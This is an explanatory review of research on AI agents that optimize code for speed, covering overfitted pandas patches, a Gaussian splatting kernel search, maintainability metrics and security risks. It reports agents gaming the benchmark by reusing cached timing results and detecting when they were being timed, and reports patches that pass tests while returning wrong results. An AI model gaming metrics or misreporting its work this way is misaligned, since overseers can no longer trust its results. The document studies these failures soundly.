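A made-up example shows how this can happen. A pandas series is a column of values in which every value has a label. This function adds two series by matching the labels, and treats a missing label as 0:

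```python
def add(a, b):
    labels = a.index.union(b.index)
    return (a.reindex(labels, fill_value=0)
            + b.reindex(labels, fill_value=0))
```

Suppose the workload adds two series of a million values whose labels are identical and in the same order. Matching the labels takes most of the time, and an agent can skip it:

```python
def add(a, b):
    if len(a) == len(b):
        return pd.Series(a.values + b.values, index=a.index)
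    labels = a.index.union(b.index)
    return (a.reindex(labels, fill_value=0)
            + b.reindex(labels, fill_value=0))
```

The new version gives the right answer on the workload, and on any test in which series of equal length have the same labels in the same order. If a holds x = 1 and y = 2, and b holds y = 10 and x = 20, the original function returns x = 21 and y = 12. The new version adds the values by position and returns x = 11 and y = 22, without an error.

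Almost none of the speedup depends on this mistake. Replacing the condition with `a.index.equals(b.index)` makes the function correct again, and comparing the two lists of labels takes one quick pass. But the version without the comparison scores slightly better on run time, and only a test with reordered labels would reveal the mistake.

Ma and colleagues found real patches cruder than this. The pandas method `groupby.apply` splits a table into groups and runs a user-supplied function on each. Some agents made it return the table unchanged, which is correct only if the user's function does nothing. Others replaced NumPy's `arange` function for the whole running program, so unrelated code that called it also got the altered version.

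Such patches can pass the benchmark's correctness check because it runs the tests for the code that the expert changed, while agents often edit other code. More than 68% of the experts' gains came from functions that the models never edited. Edits to other functions can break behavior that none of the selected tests covers, even if there are tens of thousands of them.

During development, some agents also gamed the metric. They saved results from one timing run to reuse in the next, or inspected the running program to check whether the benchmark was timing it. The benchmark now rejects both tricks. Overfitted patches are harder to reject because a patch that exploits the workload's structure looks much like a legitimate fast path.

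Ma and colleagues found these patterns by reading patches and don't report how common they were. Stronger models failed the tests less often, but they may not have written fewer overfitted patches, since tests tend to miss those.

### How the experts' edits differ

One task involved comparing pandas arrays that may have missing values. The original code converted every result to a general Python object, which is slow. The expert removed this conversion and made the workload 20.5 times as fast. Claude 3.7 Sonnet added a fast path for arrays with no missing values, which made the workload 2.3 times as fast. According to Ma and colleagues, experts typically reduce the work needed for each element, while models typically add caches, early exits and special cases, which help only when their conditions hold.

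When an agent fell short of the expert, it had also typically stopped after far fewer than the 100 actions it was allowed, as if any measurable speedup were enough.

Experts don't always write the faster code, however. The expert's small change made converting a pandas series to a dictionary 1.38 times as fast, while GPT-5 mini reached 1.98 times by converting the data to a Python list first. Ma and colleagues present the model's edit as an example of code that is harder to maintain, but someone who often converts large series might well prefer it.

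Optimizing for a particular workload can be reasonable. NumPy's maintainers accepted a change that sped up small arrays and added overhead for large ones, because small arrays were a common bottleneck. The pandas maintainers accepted a change that fixed a problem with long tables but slowed down short ones. Both groups knew about the slowdowns when they accepted the changes, whereas the user of the faulty `add` function gets wrong sums without knowing it.

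### Gaussian splatting: a search on one scene

An optimizer can also produce code that is correct on all inputs but especially fast on the optimizer's training data. Hu and Zhou (2025) measured this effect in *LLM-Powered Code Analysis and Optimization for Gaussian Splatting Kernels*. Gaussian splatting draws a three-dimensional scene from many soft, colored blobs. For each pixel, a GPU kernel blends the colors of the nearby blobs from front to back until the pixel is practically opaque.

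Hu and Zhou used the OpenEvolve framework to search for a faster kernel. GPT-5 suggested optimizations using measurements from the GPU, and a DeepSeek model wrote the code. The score combined run time with the difference between the new image and the original. The search used a single scene, a room, because evaluating a kernel took a long time.

| Kernel | Speedup on the search scene | Average speedup on the test scenes |
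|---|---|---|
| Best kernel from the search | 68% | 38% |
| Search without GPU measurements | not given | 16% |
| Tuned by hand | not given | 39% |

Almost half of the apparent gain disappeared on other scenes. Hu and Zhou call this only "potential overfitting", since some scenes may offer more room for improvement than others. The remaining gain was still worthwhile because it practically equaled their own best result by hand. The kernel also kept a speedup of at least 30% on three GPU models that the search had not used.

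One of the rewritten loops shows how a kernel can come to depend on its scene. In simplified form, the change was:

```c
// before: stops as soon as the pixel is opaque
for (j = 0; !done && j < n; j++) {
    blend(j);
}

// after: always goes through all n blobs
for (j = 0; j < n; j++) {
    if (done) continue;
    blend(j);
}
```

The second loop has a simpler condition, which lets the compiler generate code that processes several blobs per step. In the data that Hu and Zhou profiled, an average thread needed 95% of its blobs anyway, so stopping early would have saved little. In a scene with a solid wall close to the camera, most pixels would turn opaque after a few blobs, and the second loop would waste time on the rest. Both loops draw the same picture, so comparing images can't reveal the difference, but timing the loops on a second scene could.

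The models also replaced the standard exponential function with a faster, less accurate one, which sped up the kernel by about 10%. The search's score included image error, which counted at least somewhat against any replacement that visibly changed the room.

With more complicated code, the damage was worse than overfitting. Four models each rewrote Seele, an expert-optimized version of Gaussian splatting, and all four changed what it computed. GPT-5 deleted an inner loop as redundant, which badly degraded the images. After Hu and Zhou fixed this by hand, the kernel was 6% faster than the original.

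They then asked each model whether each of the four rewrites was equivalent to the original code. GPT-5 correctly answered "not equivalent" for all four, DeepSeek for two, and Gemini and Claude for one each. The test included no correct rewrites, so a model that always gave that answer would also have had a perfect score.

### Small changes in maintainability

The evidence on maintainability is less alarming. *SysLLMatic* (Peng, Gupte and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that finds the slowest parts of a program and has a language model rewrite them using a catalog of 43 optimization techniques. The system made five large Java applications 1.54 times as fast on average. Nearly all of that gain came from BioJava, a library for biological data, which became 3.62 times as fast when the system spread its work over several processor cores. The other four averaged only about 1.02 times their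 original speed.

The prompts didn't mention maintainability, so it was free to deteriorate. Peng and colleagues measured it by cyclomatic complexity, which is one plus the number of decision points in a function, such as `if` statements and loops. The averages for the files that the system processed were:

| Application | Complexity before | Complexity after | Change | Change in lines per file |
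|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioJava | 4.38 | 4.47 | +2% | +10% |
| Fop | 2.58 | 2.62 | +2% | −8% |
| PMD | 2.34 | 2.32 | −1% | −4% |
| GraphChi | 1.43 | 1.73 | +21% | +15% |
| ZXing | 5.49 | 5.68 | +3% | +15% |

GraphChi's 21% increase amounts to about one additional decision for every three functions, because its code had very few to begin with. Overall, the optimized applications did only slightly worse on this measure, and two of them ended up with shorter files.

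Manual checks of the outputs found problems that the automated tests had missed. One of 145 small C++ programs had passed its tests even though the model had removed the program's core function. The optimized version of PMD, a tool that analyzes Java code, gave different results for two of 601 files. These rates are low, but a company that optimizes thousands of programs this way should expect a few such failures.

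*Quality Assurance of LLM-generated Code* offers a second set of measurements. Its researchers took 17 bug fixes that three models had all solved and asked each model to rewrite its own patch to run faster. They then counted the warnings from CodeQL, a program that searches source code for known patterns of bad practice. The table compares the counts before and after the request for speed, for patches that still fixed the bug:

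| Model | Working patches | Security warnings: fewer / same / more | Maintainability warnings: fewer / same / more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 | 0 / 9 / 1 | 1 / 5 / 4 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 15 | 2 / 13 / 0 | 8 / 7 / 0 |

Security counts hardly changed. Maintainability counts got worse for GPT-4o and better for DeepSeek, so there is no sign of a general trade-off between maintainability and speed. For the third model, Claude 4 Sonnet, most security and maintainability counts stayed the same.

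The timings behind this comparison are doubtful, though. On one task from the web framework Django, the tests took 38.8 seconds with GPT-4o's initial patch. They took about 14 seconds with the rewritten patch, whether the prompt asked for speed, low memory use or maintainability. Conditions on the test machine, a laptop, could explain such a drop better than the patches can. The memory figures raise the same suspicion. For all ten working patches that GPT-4o rewrote for speed, memory use rose from between 21 and 111 megabytes to between 168 and 223, whatever the patch did. If some of the patches never became faster, their unchanged warning counts can't show whether making code faster adds warnings.

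### What warning counts miss

CodeQL's warning counts depend on which patterns its rules describe. The study used 46 rules for security and 39 for maintainability, and a few of them determined the totals. Each model's original patches triggered more than 400 maintainability warnings, and 360 to 365 of them came from a single rule about modules that import each other. Nearly all the warnings were in one task from the xarray library. All the new security warnings came from one rule about storing sensitive data in readable form.

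A badly overfitted patch may break no rules. The faulty `add` function from the pandas example is short and tidy, and its extra `if` raises its complexity from one to two. A reader can't tell from either number that the function returns wrong sums.

Cyclomatic complexity also rose by only 2% in BioJava, although the optimized code runs in parallel. Anyone who changes it has to make sure the parallel tasks don't interfere with one another, which wasn't a concern when they ran in sequence. The measure counts branches, so it doesn't reflect this added difficulty. Averaging over whole files further dilutes the effect of a difficult function.

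*Quality Assurance of LLM-generated Code* reports on workshops with participants from seven organizations, who named maintainability as their main concern about generated code, especially in large systems with parts that are 10 to 15 years old. They also complained that there is no reliable way to measure it. Timing an experienced developer modifying the optimized code would test maintainability more directly than counting warnings, but would be far more expensive.

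### Security after speed optimization

Apart from these warning counts, none of the studies described here compares a program's security before and after an AI system made it faster. Such optimization could weaken security, because many protections slow a program without changing its results in ordinary use.

A bounds check is one example. Before a C function reads entry i of a table with n entries, it can make sure that the entry exists:

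```c
if (i < 0 || i >= n) return -1;
return table[i];
```

Deleting the first line saves up to two comparisons per call and doesn't change the result for valid values of i. But when i = n, the function now reads past the end of the table, into memory that might hold another user's data. A program can often keep the protection and most of the speed by checking the whole range once before a loop instead of checking every entry inside it.

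Timing leaks are harder to avoid. The following function checks whether a 16-byte access code is correct:

```python
def same(code, guess):
    diff = 0
    for x, y in zip(code, guess):
        diff |= x ^ y        # stays 0 only if all bytes match
    return diff == 0
```

A constant-time comparison of a 16-byte secret always examines all 16 bytes. Stopping at the first mismatch gives the same answer for every guess and is usually much faster, so an optimizer would tend to make that change. The run time then depends on how many leading bytes are correct. An attacker who can measure it precisely tries all 256 values for the first byte, keeps the one that takes longest, and moves on to the next. This takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 different guesses, compared with up to 3.4 × 10³⁸ without the leak. The faster version can't avoid the leak, because a comparison can't both stop early and take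 equally long for every guess. Even a proof that the two versions always return the same answer would not reveal the leak, just as correctness proofs for compilers don't cover a password left in memory.

Language models omit protections even when nobody asks for fast code. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) cites a finding that the C code they write often lacks bounds checks and overflow protection. In *SecureForge* (2026), researchers told leading models to write secure code, and one version of the prompt named the kinds of weakness they would test for. More than 13% of the programs passed their unit tests but were still vulnerable. Rewarding speed is unlikely to make models more careful, but these results don't show how much less careful it makes them.

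A direct experiment would not be difficult. Researchers could take programs with known protections, have an AI system optimize them for speed, and then attack the original and optimized versions.

### Asking for several qualities at once

If unmeasured properties suffer, the obvious remedy is to ask models for them, and the results for security are encouraging. *SecureForge* used examples of insecure code to test and improve its instructions to the models, which then wrote more secure code that passed more of its tests. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) repeated earlier experiments with techniques for improving generated code and mostly obtained similar security scores. One technique scored 93.6%, compared with 95.0% originally, and another scored 66.8%, compared with 73.1%. Neither result comes from experiments that asked for fast code.

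Simply naming a quality in the prompt is less reliable and can break working code. *Quality Assurance of LLM-generated Code* reports that only two of GPT-4o's 17 working patches still fixed their bugs after the model was asked to make them more secure. This was partly a formatting problem, since many of the rewritten patches no longer matched the files they were supposed to change.

Peng and colleagues named several performance goals in the same prompt, but the system's feedback to the model after each attempt came from run time alone. These are the average results for the five Java applications, where a factor above 1 is an improvement:

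| Goal | Average factor |
|---|---|
| Run time | 1.54 |
| Work completed per second | 1.54 |
| Energy use | 1.24 |
| Memory use | 1.02 |
| Processor cycles | 0.93 |

The goals tied to a shorter run time improved. Memory use barely changed, and processor cycles increased, mainly because the parallel version of BioJava needed more than twice as many. This is weak evidence, since there were only five applications and one of them dominates the averages. But it fits the simple explanation that the model improved what the system measured, whatever else the prompt requested.

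None of these studies asked a model for speed together with security or maintainability and then measured both.
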